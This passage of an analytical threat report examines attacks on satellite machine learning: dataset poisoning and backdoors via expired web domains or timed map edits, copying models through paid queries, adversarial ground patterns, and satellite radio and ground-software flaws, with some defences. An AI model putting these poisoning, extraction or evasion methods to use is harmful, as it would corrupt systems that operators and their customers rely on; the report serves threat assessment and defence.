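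The 108 attacks produced 6,206 plausible chains, or about 57 per attack. Ear and colleagues take this number as a sign of how uncertain the details are. They also found that better protection of the links between satellites and users could have stopped nearly half the attacks, which fits the large share of radio attacks in the longer survey.

Peled and colleagues reject this kind of reconstruction. They mark each detail as reported, inferred or unknown, and infer only broad steps that the evidence strongly implies. Their method is safer for deciding whether anyone has attacked a model. A reconstructed chain might include a fooled model only because the attack could have worked that way, and counting it would mean treating a guess as a known attack. Reconstruction is more useful to a defender, who has to plan for every plausible route. Neither method can identify an attack on a model if no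 report contains any sign of it.

### Why are there no known cases?

One explanation is that there was little to attack. More than half the incidents in the survey by Peled and colleagues date from before 2019, and Φ-sat-1, with its onboard cloud filter, launched only in 2020. Onboard agents for avoiding jammers and models for scheduling beams still exist mainly in simulations, so someone who jams a working satellite today will rarely encounter a defence that uses machine learning. This explanation works well for onboard models, though it will become less convincing as more satellites carry them. It is much weaker for the ground segment, where most satellite machine learning runs and where customers can already pay to query some of the models.

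Attackers also have easier options. Denial-of-service attacks take little expertise and can start quickly. Someone can jam a link without knowing anything about the software at the other end, and a missile can destroy a ground station, as one did in Israel in March 2026. Even attackers who get inside a system often choose something crude. Via Satellite describes how intruders filmed themselves deleting data from the Emirati company Space42 that same month. They may well have had the kind of access that poisoning requires, but they used it to do damage that everyone could see.

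That explanation makes sense for an attacker who wants attention or immediate disruption. It doesn't explain why nobody has caught a thief copying a model or a smuggler hiding a ship from a detector, because flooding a website would help neither of them. Either such attackers are rare or their attacks are hard to notice.

An attack on a model could easily look like a fault. Models make mistakes anyway, so an engineer who found that a cloud filter had thrown away a clear picture would probably suspect bad training before sabotage. Limited telemetry makes errors harder to spot, and many operators may never look for an attack. Peled and colleagues find that space standards offer little guidance on detecting hostile inputs or checking a model after launch.

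The survey would leave out any attack that an operator mistook for a fault, because it excludes ordinary technical failures unless public reports describe something hostile or suspicious. Public reports also rarely give enough detail to identify which part of a satellite was affected, let alone which software.

Investigators have struggled to determine whether an attack caused even obvious damage to a satellite. In 1998 a malfunction turned the X-ray sensor of ROSAT, a German-American satellite, towards the sun and damaged it permanently. Intruders had broken into the NASA centre that, according to Ear and colleagues, controlled the satellite, but people still dispute whether they caused the malfunction. The case therefore doesn't prove that a cyber attack can physically damage a satellite, although Ear and colleagues cite it as proof. The cause of a slight drop in a model's accuracy would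 be even harder to establish.

Secrecy could hide other cases. Governments classify attacks on their satellites, companies have reputations to protect, and attackers may stay silent for years. Hackers attacked Dozor-Teleport, a Russian satellite communications company, in 2023, and the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance admitted responsibility only in August 2025, according to Via Satellite's *10 Defining Moments in Cybersecurity and Space in 2025*. RAND's experts described similar secrecy around well-funded state attacks.

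More than 200 incidents became public, including many by states, so secrecy has limits. But most of those incidents cut off a service or took over a signal, which outsiders could notice. Copying a model leaves the original working, and a ship that a detector misses doesn't appear in the results. Victims can't report attacks they don't discover, and attackers who profit from them have reason to keep quiet.

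Of the four explanations, the shortage of targets and the easier options have the most evidence. Together they are enough to explain the absence of attacks on onboard models and of attacks by people who want publicity. Secrecy and confusion with faults could let an attack go unnoticed, but they aren't evidence that one has happened. They matter most for models on the ground. A hacktivist who had visibly broken an operator's model would probably have boasted about it. But if a competitor had copied the model, or a state had slipped false pictures into its training data, the public record might look the same as it does now.

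### Attack the model or the satellite?

Thummala and colleagues argue that an intruder who can command a spacecraft has little need for subtlety, and could switch off the camera as easily as corrupt the model. If the intruder only wants the satellite to stop working, altering the model takes more effort and might fail, without doing any more damage. The simulated attacks by Thummala and colleagues start from access to the spacecraft's software, so they show what such an intruder could do to a model but not that the intruder would choose to do it.

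Few attackers gain control of a satellite. In Via Satellite, Poirier calls hacking a satellite "a complex and tedious endeavor". It can be done with permission. GPS Daily reports that a European competition in 2025 used three working satellites for live exploits, in a secure environment separate from their commercial operations. An attacker without permission would first have to find a way in, usually through the ground segment.

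Someone who can't break into a satellite system may only be able to attack its model. A farmer who wants to hide illegal clearing from a satellite survey has no use for the command link, but might be able to disguise the field. Poisoning a public dataset or copying a model through paid queries doesn't require a break-in either. These attacks are less certain to work, because the disguise may fail or the operator may never use the poisoned data, and the attacker may not find out whether they succeeded.

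An intruder who already has access may still prefer to attack the model because that is easier to deny. Switching off a camera leaves a gap that customers notice, and probably a command in a log. If a detector misses one particular ship but finds all the others, the service keeps running and the operator has no obvious reason to investigate. That helps an intruder who wants to use the same access again.

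Some attacks are easier to deny than others. A tarpaulin over a ship's deck has innocent explanations, but a backdoor in a model file has hardly any, and investigators who find one can ask who had access to the file. A satellite that stops responding might have suffered a radiation fault or a battery failure. An intruder who expects a thorough investigation might therefore be safer disabling the satellite than planting a backdoor.

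The effects of an attack on a model can also outlast the attacker's access. Jamming stops when the transmitter is turned off, and an operator that finds an intruder can change the passwords and close the connection. But if the intruder has already poisoned the training data, the operator may keep training flawed models on it, including models for satellites that haven't launched yet. Destroying a satellite is also permanent, but the owner will know about it and can order a replacement.

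This advantage isn't guaranteed. New training data may dilute the false examples, and an operator that switches datasets may remove the flaw without knowing it was there. Poisoning suits an attacker who can wait months for a result and accept that it may never come, while one who needs a satellite blind on a particular night would do better to jam it.

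## What could hobbyists, lone hackers and activists do?

People with little money and no inside access can rarely get into a satellite, so they seldom have to choose between attacking it and attacking its model. From outside, they have four options: listening to radio signals, finding flaws in the parts and software that satellites use, adding bad examples to public training data, and laying out patterns where a camera will capture them. Peled and colleagues put all of these people in tier 1, but people in that tier want different things, and no single deterrent works on all of them.

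### Who they are and what would stop them

Curious hobbyists want to know whether something can be done. Receiving satellite signals is a popular pastime, and members of SatNOGS, an open network of more than 400 ground stations, publish the signals they receive through the network. Most hobbyists could lose a job, and perhaps a radio licence, so a clear law against transmitting to someone else's satellite probably stops them.

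Security researchers want to publish a finding, get credit for it and usually see the flaw fixed. Legal threats might scare them off, but the flaw would still be there for someone else to find. Operators would do better to make flaws easy to report. In *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe having to guess at security contacts when they tried to warn companies about exposed satellite traffic. They also turned down rewards that required them to keep quiet.

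Publicity seekers want an audience and don't much mind which target they attack to get it. A real chance of arrest would deter them, and so would an attack that nobody noticed. Hacktivists want an audience for a cause and choose targets for what those targets represent. The threat of arrest is weak when they live in a country that approves of the attack, and some hacktivist groups are fronts for states. Hacktivists are probably discouraged more by websites that stay online and journalists who check claims before repeating them.

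### Listening

Zhang and colleagues set up a satellite television dish in San Diego and pointed it at geostationary satellites, which stay above the same spot on the equator. The parts they list cost $650 in total, though they give $600 in their text and UC San Diego's *The Sky is Full of Secrets* gives $800. They only listened, receiving signals from 39 satellites and 411 transponders, the relays on a satellite that rebroadcast signals to the ground.

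Half the links carried unencrypted internet traffic. T-Mobile was using satellites to connect remote phone masts, and a nine-hour recording of its traffic revealed the phone numbers of 2,711 users. The traffic also exposed the contents of calls and text messages. Other links carried passwords for Walmart's stock system in Mexico, the locations of Mexican military aircraft and vehicles, and data that identified ships owned by the US military. T-Mobile, Walmart and KPU, an Alaskan telephone company, turned on encryption after the researchers warned them.

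Pavur and Martinovic had already reported in 2020 that many satellite internet providers sent sensitive customer traffic unencrypted. The problem extends beyond geostationary satellites. Laskov (2026), in *Cybersecurity analysis of the Iridium satellite network*, summarises a study that found no encryption on the voice, messaging and data services of Iridium, a low-orbit network with about 2.5 million subscribers.

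The equipment was cheap, but the work was hard. A dish with a hobbyist's motor loses satellites at the edges of the sky unless its owner aligns it very precisely. The researchers also had to decode seven sets of protocols, five of which they had never seen described in public research. Via Satellite reports that they spent three years developing and using the system. They have since published their software, so the next person will need far less skill. Their single dish could still receive internet traffic from only 14.3% of the world's satellites in its frequency band, and only one side of each exchange.

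Eavesdropping doesn't change anything a model receives, so it can't fool or corrupt one. It could help someone prepare an attack, for instance by revealing a password or supplying data for training a substitute model. But the traffic that Zhang and colleagues describe is mostly phone calls, business records and military logistics, so an eavesdropper who wanted to attack a model would need some luck to find anything useful.

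An attacker who can also send traffic has more options. *FRAME* (2025), a method for scoring the risk of attacks on machine learning, includes a hypothetical case in which someone infects a group of customers' devices on a satellite network. The attacker varies the devices' traffic, watches which beams the satellite activates, and repeats this until the model that schedules the beams wastes capacity. A lone hacker might manage this if the devices were badly protected, but there is no system to attack yet because learned beam scheduling hasn't gone beyond simulations.

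### Finding flaws in parts and software

Small satellites often use standard parts that an outsider can also buy and take apart. Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues (2026) did this in *SatBleed* with command radios from three suppliers, choosing models that private customers can obtain.

The paper is named after the worst flaw it describes, which is in the NanoCom AX100, a radio from the Danish company GomSpace. GomSpace uses the same radio in satellites and ground stations, and the ground version responds to requests that only a satellite should accept. An attacker who imitates the satellite can therefore make the ground station transmit the key that authenticates commands, even if the telemetry is encrypted.

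Planta and colleagues confirmed that the flaw exists but didn't test it on a working mission. To estimate how many missions it affects, they studied SatNOGS recordings from 64 active missions that appear to use the radio, and judged 28 plausibly vulnerable. They call this a lower bound because they left out missions whose signals they couldn't classify. But they also had to assume that the missions use GomSpace's own ground equipment and run firmware (built-in software) like the version they tested. If some missions don't, the true number could be below 28. CYSAT, a space security conference, leaves out these assumptions and reports on its news pages that attackers can hijack command links on at least 28 missions.

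A hobbyist would still find it hard to take over one of these satellites. A satellite in low orbit is within range for only a few minutes at a time, a few times a day. The attacker needs a directional antenna and enough power to reach it, and has to correct for the frequency shift caused by the satellite's speed. The authorities could also trace repeated transmissions to the antenna. Two of the suppliers, GomSpace and Endurosat, plan to fix the flaws in their next generation of radios, and GomSpace also plans fixes for some current models. Satellites already in orbit are harder to repair, since a failed update to the radio could permanently cut off contact.

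The flaw in a CubeSpace reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite to face a new direction, is much less useful to an outsider. According to Lutra Security's *Improper verification of cryptographic signature in CubeSpace CW0057 Reaction Wheel* (2026), the wheel checked new firmware for accidental damage but not for who had written it. Anyone with physical access could therefore load malicious firmware, but the flaw can't be exploited remotely, and CubeSpace rates the practical risk as low. A new version of the firmware can verify signatures, but customers have to switch the feature on. A hobbyist can't touch a wheel in orbit, so this flaw matters more for suppliers and people who handle the satellite before launch.

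Ground software is easier to study because much of it is free to download. *Burning Trashing Spacecraft Crashing* (Olchawa and Starcik, 2025) demonstrated an attack on Yamcs, an open-source mission control program, that began with a deceptive message to an operator. Red Hot Cyber, an Italian security news site, reports that the attack changed a simulated satellite's orbit and that the operator's screen did not immediately show the change. The site also reports five flaws in Yamcs, seven in a similar program called OpenC3 Cosmos and four in a package of NASA's core Flight System.

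Another NASA program, a browser-based console for commanding spacecraft and instruments, had no login. SC Media's *NASA ground control software vulnerability could allow spacecraft access* (2026) explains that an attacker could have sent commands through an exposed network port or by luring an operator to a malicious web page. The security company Cycode disclosed the flaw in August 2026, and version 2.5.2 fixes it. CYSAT later reported that NASA was shelving the console after a second security fix.

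Satellite builders used to rely on outsiders not knowing how their systems worked. CPS-VO's *Satellite Security Lags Decades Behind the State of the Art* summarises a study of three low-orbit satellites, which found that they lacked protections common in phones and laptops. Developers told the researchers that the industry depended on obscurity. Ali Abbasi, who worked on both that study and SatBleed, told the German science news service idw that the industry can no longer count on this, because low-orbit satellites have so many ways to connect. Laskov (2026) argues in *Hacker's guide to satellite cybersecurity* that only a shortage of good open-source tools held researchers back. Romel Marin presented a set of such tools at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2026, and AI tools may lower the skill required further.

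None of these flaws is in a machine learning model. A publicity seeker who used one of these flaws to take command of a satellite would have little reason to tamper with its model, since changing the orbit would attract much more attention than making a cloud filter less accurate.

### Hacking with permission

Contests let hobbyists and researchers attack real satellites legally. In August 2023 the US Air Force and Space Force held the final of their Hack-A-Sat contest on Moonlighter, a small satellite that the Aerospace Corporation had built for the purpose. The Italian team mHACKeroni won the $50,000 first prize. The European contest of 2025 used three working satellites.

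A demonstration by the French defence company Thales in April 2023 came closer to an attack on a model. ESA let a Thales team attack OPS-SAT, a satellite it used for experiments. The team started with ordinary user access, ran its own code on board and altered pictures from the camera before the satellite sent them down. Thales said the team could also mask selected areas of the ground and hide its activity from ESA. Any model that analysed those pictures would have received false input, though Thales wasn't trying to fool one. An outsider would first have needed to get the access that ESA gave the team.

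More of these tests are likely. In April 2026, the Aerospace Corporation replied to a call for information about a small-satellite mission for testing cybersecurity (*Request for Information*, 2026), and CYSAT reports that ESA's CyberCUBE satellite will test defences in orbit. Neither mission has to involve machine learning, but an operator could use a satellite like this to test whether an outsider can fool an onboard model, which no public contest has yet tried to do.

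### Poisoning public training data

Poisoning a public dataset can be very cheap. Many of the huge picture collections used to train general image models are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When a web domain expires, anyone can buy it and put up different pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the 400 million captioned pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

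Poisoning 0.01% of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) did this to an image model by poisoning 300 of its 3 million training examples.

The $60 figure doesn't apply to most satellite datasets, though. BigEarthNet, for example, takes its pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites and its labels from an official land survey, and developers download the whole collection as a finished package, so an outsider has no expired domain to buy. Changing 0.01% of its roughly 590,000 labelled image patches, or about 59, would mean breaking into the archive or persuading people to download a doctored copy.

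Datasets that depend on volunteers are more exposed. SkyScript pairs 2.6 million overhead images with descriptions based on OpenStreetMap, a map that anyone can edit. A hobbyist could mislabel a few hundred buildings for free. Other volunteers would probably correct many of the errors, but the timing of the edits could matter more than their number. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that someone who edits Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot can get false text into the copy that developers use, even if editors remove it from the site minutes later. The same method might work on map data.

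Poisoning could also reach satellite models indirectly. Some developers start with a general image model trained on pictures from the web, then adapt it to satellite images. A backdoor in the general model might survive this adaptation, but the further training could weaken it.

A hobbyist could afford to try this attack but might never learn whether the backdoor worked. A researcher can avoid that problem by training a test model on the poisoned data and publishing the result. A hacktivist gains little from an effect that may go unnoticed. Dataset owners can make the attack harder by publishing a digital fingerprint of each picture, so developers can reject any picture that has changed.

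### Patterns on the ground

Physical patterns can fool image models reliably at close range. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The target model misread the sign in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried a similar attack on aerial images in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They used a computer to design patterns that would lower a car detector's confidence, printed them, and placed them on car roofs or on the ground around the cars. The detector became much worse at finding the cars. But the camera was far closer than a satellite, and the researchers could test their designs on the detector, which an outsider usually can't do.

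Distance is a serious problem for the attacker. In the sharpest commercial satellite pictures, each pixel is about 30 centimetres across on the ground, so a car is about six pixels wide and any fine detail in a printed pattern disappears. A pattern 20 pixels across would have to measure six metres, or 200 metres for Sentinel-2, whose sharpest pixels are ten metres across. An activist group could lay out the six-metre pattern with a few tarpaulins, but the 200-metre one would take a large field and a lot of paint. Clouds, shadows and the angle of the sun would also change how the pattern looked from one pass to the next.

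A pattern that hides a vehicle from a detector may itself be easy to detect. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, designed 24 patches to hide cars, buses, trucks and vans in drone pictures. The patches often fooled the vehicle detector, but on average they were 24% easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide. An operator who suspects such an attack could therefore train a second model to look for patches. Militaries have used decoys for much longer and face the same difficulty.

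Amateurs would therefore struggle to hide something for long with patterns, but they could use them effectively to make a point. A researcher or publicity seeker could show that a model mistakes a car park covered in tarpaulins for a harbour, and would want people to discover the trick. Activists who want people to see a message from above can write it on the ground without needing to fool a model.

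### What hacktivists actually do

Hacktivists rarely attack machine learning on satellites. Most of the attacks that Poirier counts are floods of traffic against websites, and data leaks are also common. Both suit a group that wants to respond to the news within hours. The group can take a screenshot of the error page on a flooded website, or hand leaked files to journalists. The files only need to look convincing for a day or two, so they can be old, already public or even from a different organisation than the one named.

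A leak that included training pictures or the model file could help someone else attack the model. Hacktivists tend to choose documents for how embarrassing they are, so they would probably release such files by accident.

Hackers and activists have almost nothing to lose by exaggerating. "We hacked a satellite" attracts far more attention than "we slowed down a contractor's website", and few readers can tell whether it's true. The victim may not want to discuss its security, and denying the claim would generate more coverage. A reputation for hacking satellites also helps a group attract recruits and money.

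Governments may react to a false claim as well. In March 2022 a group linked to Anonymous, a loose hacktivist movement, claimed without proof that it had shut down the control centre of the Russian space agency. Dmitry Rogozin, who ran the agency, denied it and warned that Russia would treat the hacking of its satellites as a justification for war, as Reuters reported in *Russia space agency head says satellite hacking would justify war* (2022).

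Groups also choose when to publicise their attacks, as the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance did with its attack on Dozor-Teleport, which it had carried out during the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny. Via Satellite, drawing on Poirier's account, comments that publicising an attack can matter as much as carrying it out.

Machine learning would let hacktivists make a new kind of claim that is hard to disprove. Image models make mistakes every day, so a group could find a ship that a public detector had missed and claim to have caused the error. An operator could check the claim only if it had kept the original picture, the version of the model that analysed it and a record of the training data. Without those, the operator could say that the error looked ordinary but couldn't show that nobody had interfered.

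## Would terrorists or armed groups attack satellite machine learning?

Shigol and colleagues expect terrorist groups, tier 3 in the six-tier model, to want disruption and public distrust. They suggest such groups might jam communications, feed false readings to sensors, or add misleading noise to the data that models process. Peled and colleagues add that terrorists will accept legal risk and harm to bystanders. For example, a terrorist group that sabotaged a beam-scheduling model would want the customers who lost their connections to be frightened, or at least angry, while a company that did the same to a rival would worry that those customers might sue.

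Neither paper develops the argument much further. Shigol and colleagues match their results to particular kinds of attacker, but they don't link any attack to terrorists.

Pavur and Martinovic judged terrorist groups willing and able to carry out five of their 16 kinds of attack: jamming, replaying recorded commands, hijacking broadcasts, spreading ordinary malware and tricking staff. They thought terrorists neither able nor inclined to falsify sensor input or corrupt satellite imagery, the two kinds closest to an attack on a model. That contradicts Shigol and colleagues, who list false sensor readings among the attacks terrorists might try.

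Both papers offer judgements, so it helps to look at what armed groups have done. Peled and colleagues match many of their incidents to attackers, but don't name terrorists among those attackers. Pavur and Martinovic's chronology includes armed groups such as the Tamil Tigers, insurgents in Iraq and Hamas. Some of the difference may come from how researchers label groups, since one might class an Iranian-backed militia as a terrorist group and another as an arm of the Iranian state.

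### Using a satellite to broadcast

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, fought for an independent state in the north and east of Sri Lanka. They wanted a satellite to broadcast radio and television to audiences abroad, according to SpaceDaily's *Sri Lanka's Tamil Rebels Using Satellite Illegally* (2007).

In March 2005 the Tamil Tigers announced that they were sending programmes to the satellite Europe Star 1 from a hidden site in northern Sri Lanka. The satellite was later renamed Intelsat 12. In April 2007 its operator accused the group of "signal piracy" and said it was looking for technical ways to stop the transmissions (Intelsat, 2007). On 26 April the Sri Lankan government announced that Intelsat had cut off the broadcasts the previous weekend, according to SpaceDaily's *Satellite Operator Shuts Down Tiger Broadcasts In Sri Lanka* (2007).

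It was never clear how much hacking this took. The Tigers insisted that they had done nothing illegal, and they may have gained access to the satellite through a proxy. If so, the case looks more like a customer hiding its identity than a hijacking. Pavur and Martinovic call it hijacking and date it from 2007 to 2009. Those dates are hard to reconcile with an announcement in 2005 and a shutdown in April 2007, unless they include later broadcasts on other satellites.

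Either way, the Tigers needed the satellite to keep working. According to Pavur and Martinovic, Hamas broke into the signals of Israeli news stations in the 2010s. Hamas also wanted an audience, and anyone watching those channels would have noticed the intrusion at once.

### Watching drone video

Iranian-backed militants in Iraq regularly captured live video from American Predator drones over an unprotected link, according to Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009), which reproduces a Wall Street Journal report. The video could have helped them avoid or monitor American operations. The newspaper named SkyGrabber, a $25.95 program, as one of their tools.

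US forces discovered that Iraqi militants were intercepting drone video when they captured a Shiite militant in December 2008 whose laptop contained recordings of it (IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*). Militants in Afghanistan had intercepted video too. A senior defence official said there was no evidence that anyone had jammed the drones or taken control of them (Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*).

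The $26 figure, which made the story famous, may be wrong. Graham (2009), in *SkyGrabber is for porn not for hacking Predator drones*, argued that the program couldn't intercept live drone video at all, so the militants must have used something else as well or instead. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* (2009) objected to the word "hacking", since the militants had only received an unprotected signal. Predators also send video directly to troops nearby, so some of the intercepted signals may never have passed through a satellite.

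The militants kept quiet about their eavesdropping. Announcing it would have prompted the Americans to encrypt the link. Pavur and Martinovic rate terrorist groups as able to eavesdrop but not interested. This case, which appears in their chronology, suggests that they underestimated the groups' interest.

### A missile at a ground station

On 9 March 2026 Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese armed group, fired several missiles at central Israel. Two got through. One hit the town of Ramle, and the other hit a satellite ground station in the Ela Valley, near Beit Shemesh, and wounded two people (Fabian (2026), in *IDF*). The station belongs to SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, and has about 120 antennas.

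Hezbollah said it was attacking the Israeli army's communications and cyber defence division. Fabian, the Times of Israel's military correspondent, describes a civilian site that the Communications Ministry built in 1972 and the state privatised in 2008. The two accounts are not completely incompatible. Advanced Television's *SES teleport hit by missile strike* (2026) reports that the station also carries military communications, while Poirier, writing in Via Satellite, thinks that most and possibly all of its customers are civilian. Stations like this often serve many customers, and RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, argues that a base serving several states is a high-value target for that reason.

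Reports also disagree about the weapon. CTech's *IDF admits defense failure after Hezbollah precision missile hits key satellite hub* identifies it as a Fateh-110, an Iranian-made ballistic missile with a heavy warhead, but the fact-checking site Misbar (2026) says it was probably a Fadi 6. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Hezbollah's barrage of missiles catches Israel off-guard* (2026) said Hezbollah's stocks included Fateh-110s from Iran. If it was a Fateh-110, the attack depended on a weapon that few armed groups could get without help from a state.

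Poirier writes that the missile destroyed SES's ground stations, which is probably too strong. The Israeli military admitted "heavy damage". In a statement quoted in Kratos' *Making gateways more resilient*, SES said the strike had damaged only a small part of the antenna field and hadn't affected the main facility. SES had a commercial reason to play down the damage, and it reported no injuries although rescue services and police had counted two. But SpaceNews' *Ground station operators grapple with military targeting*, published two months later, still describes damage to part of the antenna field.

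The loss of service may also have been limited. An executive quoted in SpaceNews said operators can move traffic to another ground station almost immediately if they already hold a licence to reach the satellite from there. An operator without a second licensed site would wait much longer.

The attack worked very well as publicity. Hezbollah claimed it on Telegram the same day (The Express Tribune's *Hezbollah targets Israel satellite station* (2026)) and later published footage of damaged dishes (All Israel News' *18 Israelis wounded in first Hezbollah attack on central Israel* (2026)). The Israeli military censored reports of the damage, but a driver's dashboard camera recorded the impact, and Misbar located the site from the video. The military had confirmed the hit by the next day. Dias, who runs a company that operates ground stations, called it the first deliberate attack on a commercial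 satellite ground facility in a major conflict (*Your Teleport Can't Dodge a Missile* (2026)).

### Why a model is a poor target for publicity

Suppose that Hezbollah had instead made an Israeli image-analysis model miss one vehicle in ten. There would have been no explosion for a driver to film and no broken dishes to show. Even the model's users might not have noticed. Lin and colleagues observe that space is "out of sight, out of mind" for most people, even though they rely on it every day. Most of the public wouldn't have known that the model existed, so it would have been hard to make them distrust it.

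The group would also have had trouble proving that it was responsible. The operator could have called the missed vehicles ordinary errors, as it could with a hacktivist's claim. But a hacktivist group risks very little by bluffing, whereas an armed group that wants to coerce a government has to convince it that the group caused the harm and can do it again. The best proof would be to show how the attack worked, which would help the operator fix the model. This is less of a problem with a missile. Israel said it had adjusted its defences after the strike, but it was already familiar with ballistic missiles and still failed to stop this one.

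Retaliation also has to come soon enough for people to connect it with whatever provoked it. Hezbollah presented its attacks in March 2026 as retaliation for the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. L'Orient Today's *Hezbollah claims 'direct clashes' and an 'explosive' attack in Khiam* (2026) reported that within days of resuming fire, the group had claimed a drone attack on the headquarters of an Israeli aerospace company. Poisoning is so slow that its effect might not appear until after the war.

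Some attacks on models would have quicker and more obvious effects. Overloading a model that schedules beams could cut people off within minutes, if operators ever put such models into service. Shigol and colleagues also mention false signs of orbital debris, which could make a satellite manoeuvre unnecessarily, though they call this speculative. The manoeuvre would waste fuel but have little visible effect for a group to point to.

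A group that just wants an outage has simpler ways to cause one. According to Pavur and Martinovic, a Moscow company was selling a portable GPS jammer for $4,000 in 1998, with an advertised range of 200 kilometres. A group with drones or missiles could also attack the computers that a model runs on. SpaceNews reports that drones struck Amazon's cloud infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A state probably carried out those strikes, since Iran was attacking Gulf countries at the time, but armed groups have drones too.

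All of this evidence comes from large movements fighting wars. A small terrorist cell has no ballistic missiles, so it can't copy the attack on SES. It is also less likely to have anyone who understands machine learning, and it needs publicity just as much.

### Why a group might still try deception

Armed groups often don't want an audience, so the argument from visibility doesn't always apply to them. The militants in Iraq wanted secrecy because it helped them stay alive. Hezbollah needed secrecy too, even on the day of its most visible attack. The Israeli military said its aircraft destroyed the three launchers within an hour of the missiles being fired. Hezbollah would benefit greatly from a way to hide launchers from satellites and drones, and it would never want to claim credit for doing so.

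Satellite pictures are also reaching analysts faster. Skynopy, a French company that operates ground stations, estimates that a satellite network with only a few stations typically takes 90 minutes or more to deliver a picture, and that a wider network can cut this to between 20 and 40 minutes. SpaceNews reports these figures and notes that they exclude the time needed for analysis. Skynopy sells access to such a network, so it has an interest in making the difference look important, but the trend is plausible. A launcher crew that can drive away within an hour has little to fear from a picture that arrives after 90 minutes, but it has a reason to care about the model if the picture arrives after 20 minutes and the model finds the launcher immediately.

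The crew would usually do better to use ordinary camouflage than to attack the model. A net or a shed can hide a launcher from both a model and a human analyst, so the crew doesn't need to know which of them is looking. A pattern designed to fool a model is less dependable, and an armed group could rarely test one against the model its enemy uses. The militants in Iraq, by contrast, could tell whether an interception had worked by looking at the screen.

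A state sponsor could make deception more practical by supplying designs it had already tested on similar models. Iran gave Hezbollah missiles that the group couldn't easily have developed alone, and Iran could pass on knowledge about image analysis at much less expense. There is no public evidence that any state has done this. Still, concealment gives armed groups a better reason to attack a model than the wish for chaos that Shigol and colleagues describe. The groups most likely to try such an attack are those with heavy weapons to hide and a state sponsor.

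Outsiders might learn of such an attack only by luck. The Americans learned about the intercepted drone video because they captured a man who had it on his laptop. If an armed group ever uses patterns to hide from a model, the first proof may be a printed cover that soldiers find in a captured depot, and they would have to recognise what it was for.

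## What would commercial rivals and organised criminals gain?

A satellite company that attacks a competitor profits only if it wins customers or saves money on research, and it has to keep doing business under its own name afterwards. A criminal gang can change its name, but it needs a victim or a buyer to pay it. The company might therefore want a competitor's model for what it can do, while a gang would care only about what someone would pay to get the model back or keep it secret.

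Shigol and colleagues think competitors might steal models, or poison datasets to delay a rival's launches and make its products worse. They expect organised criminals to steal data, disrupt services for hire and use ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. They cite no case of any of this happening to a satellite model. They list model theft under competitors but later call it more typical of activists and organised criminals. Competitors seem more likely to steal models, since they already have satellite pictures to run them on and customers who would buy the results.

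### Copying a model through a paid service

Besides pictures, some Earth-observation companies sell analysis, such as a daily count of the ships in a port. A competitor could buy this analysis and use it to train a copy of the model that produced it. Its orders might look like those of any other large customer.

How well this works depends on what the service reveals. If customers can upload their own pictures, the competitor gets the pairs of pictures and answers it needs. If the service returns only a number for a chosen port, the competitor never sees the picture the model analysed. It could photograph the port with its own satellite, but some ships would probably have moved between the two pictures.

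The competitor also has to compare copying with getting the labels honestly. Suppose it wants 50,000 labelled pictures. The service would supply the labels for $10,000, at 20 cents an answer, while paying people $1 a picture would cost $50,000. Copying would save $40,000, but if losing a lawsuit would cost $2 million, a 2% chance of losing one would cancel the saving. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how little a company gains by copying answers it could get cheaply by other means.

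Copying a model makes more sense when the right answers are hard to find. Almost anyone can spot a ship in a sharp picture, but somebody may have to visit a field to learn which crop is growing there. If each visit cost $20, the competitor would spend $1 million making the visits itself, and copying would be cheaper on average unless its chance of losing the lawsuit were close to 50%. The most tempting models to copy are therefore probably those trained on years of field surveys.

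An operator can make copying harder by limiting how much one customer can order and by leaving out the model's confidence in each answer. It could also add a few harmless mistakes, as mapmakers used to add streets that didn't exist. If a competitor's product repeated the mistakes, the operator would have good evidence of copying.

Even a close copy of a model might be less useful than the competitor expected. It would have been trained on pictures from one company's camera and might do worse on pictures from another's. It would also be out of date once the operator retrained the original. The competitor would still need fresh pictures to analyse, which are usually the more expensive part of the business.

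### What companies fight over in court

One lawsuit in the satellite industry is over people and documents, not queries. MMA Design worked with Capella on a radar satellite for most of 2016, until Capella ended the partnership. According to Law Week Colorado's *Satellite Trade Secrets Defendant Countersues for Conspiracy*, MMA claims that a consultant Capella hired two days later had taken a company computer and thousands of files. MMA also says its secrets helped Capella design the satellite "faster and cheaper". These are MMA's allegations, and a defendant has countersued.

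If MMA is right, Capella got both designs and someone who could explain them. A company that copies a model through queries gets neither, because it learns only how the model responds, not how the engineers chose the training data or which approaches they abandoned. Hiring a rival's former staff or contractors can provide that knowledge, and it is legal as long as they don't bring the rival's secrets with them.

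It's unclear how courts would treat answers a competitor bought. In a 2026 case between Neuron Space and Blue Cubed, a federal court held that photographs of the outside of hardware weren't trade secrets, partly because the industry already knew the design (Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Addresses Trade-Secret Protection When Startups Pitch to Venture Capital Investors* (2026)). A competitor might argue that answers on sale to every customer aren't secret either. The operator would then do better to sue for breach of contract, if its terms forbid customers from training competing models.

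The same court found that passing a trade-secret document to a third party without permission was misappropriation. That would make a stolen model file riskier to handle than a copy built from purchased answers. But the owner still has to show what the secret was and how the other company took it. A federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI because the complaint didn't show this adequately, although xAI could refile (ALTO Litigation's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*). A smaller satellite company with less money for lawyers might not sue, which reduces the risk to whoever copied its model.

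### Would a company sabotage its rival?

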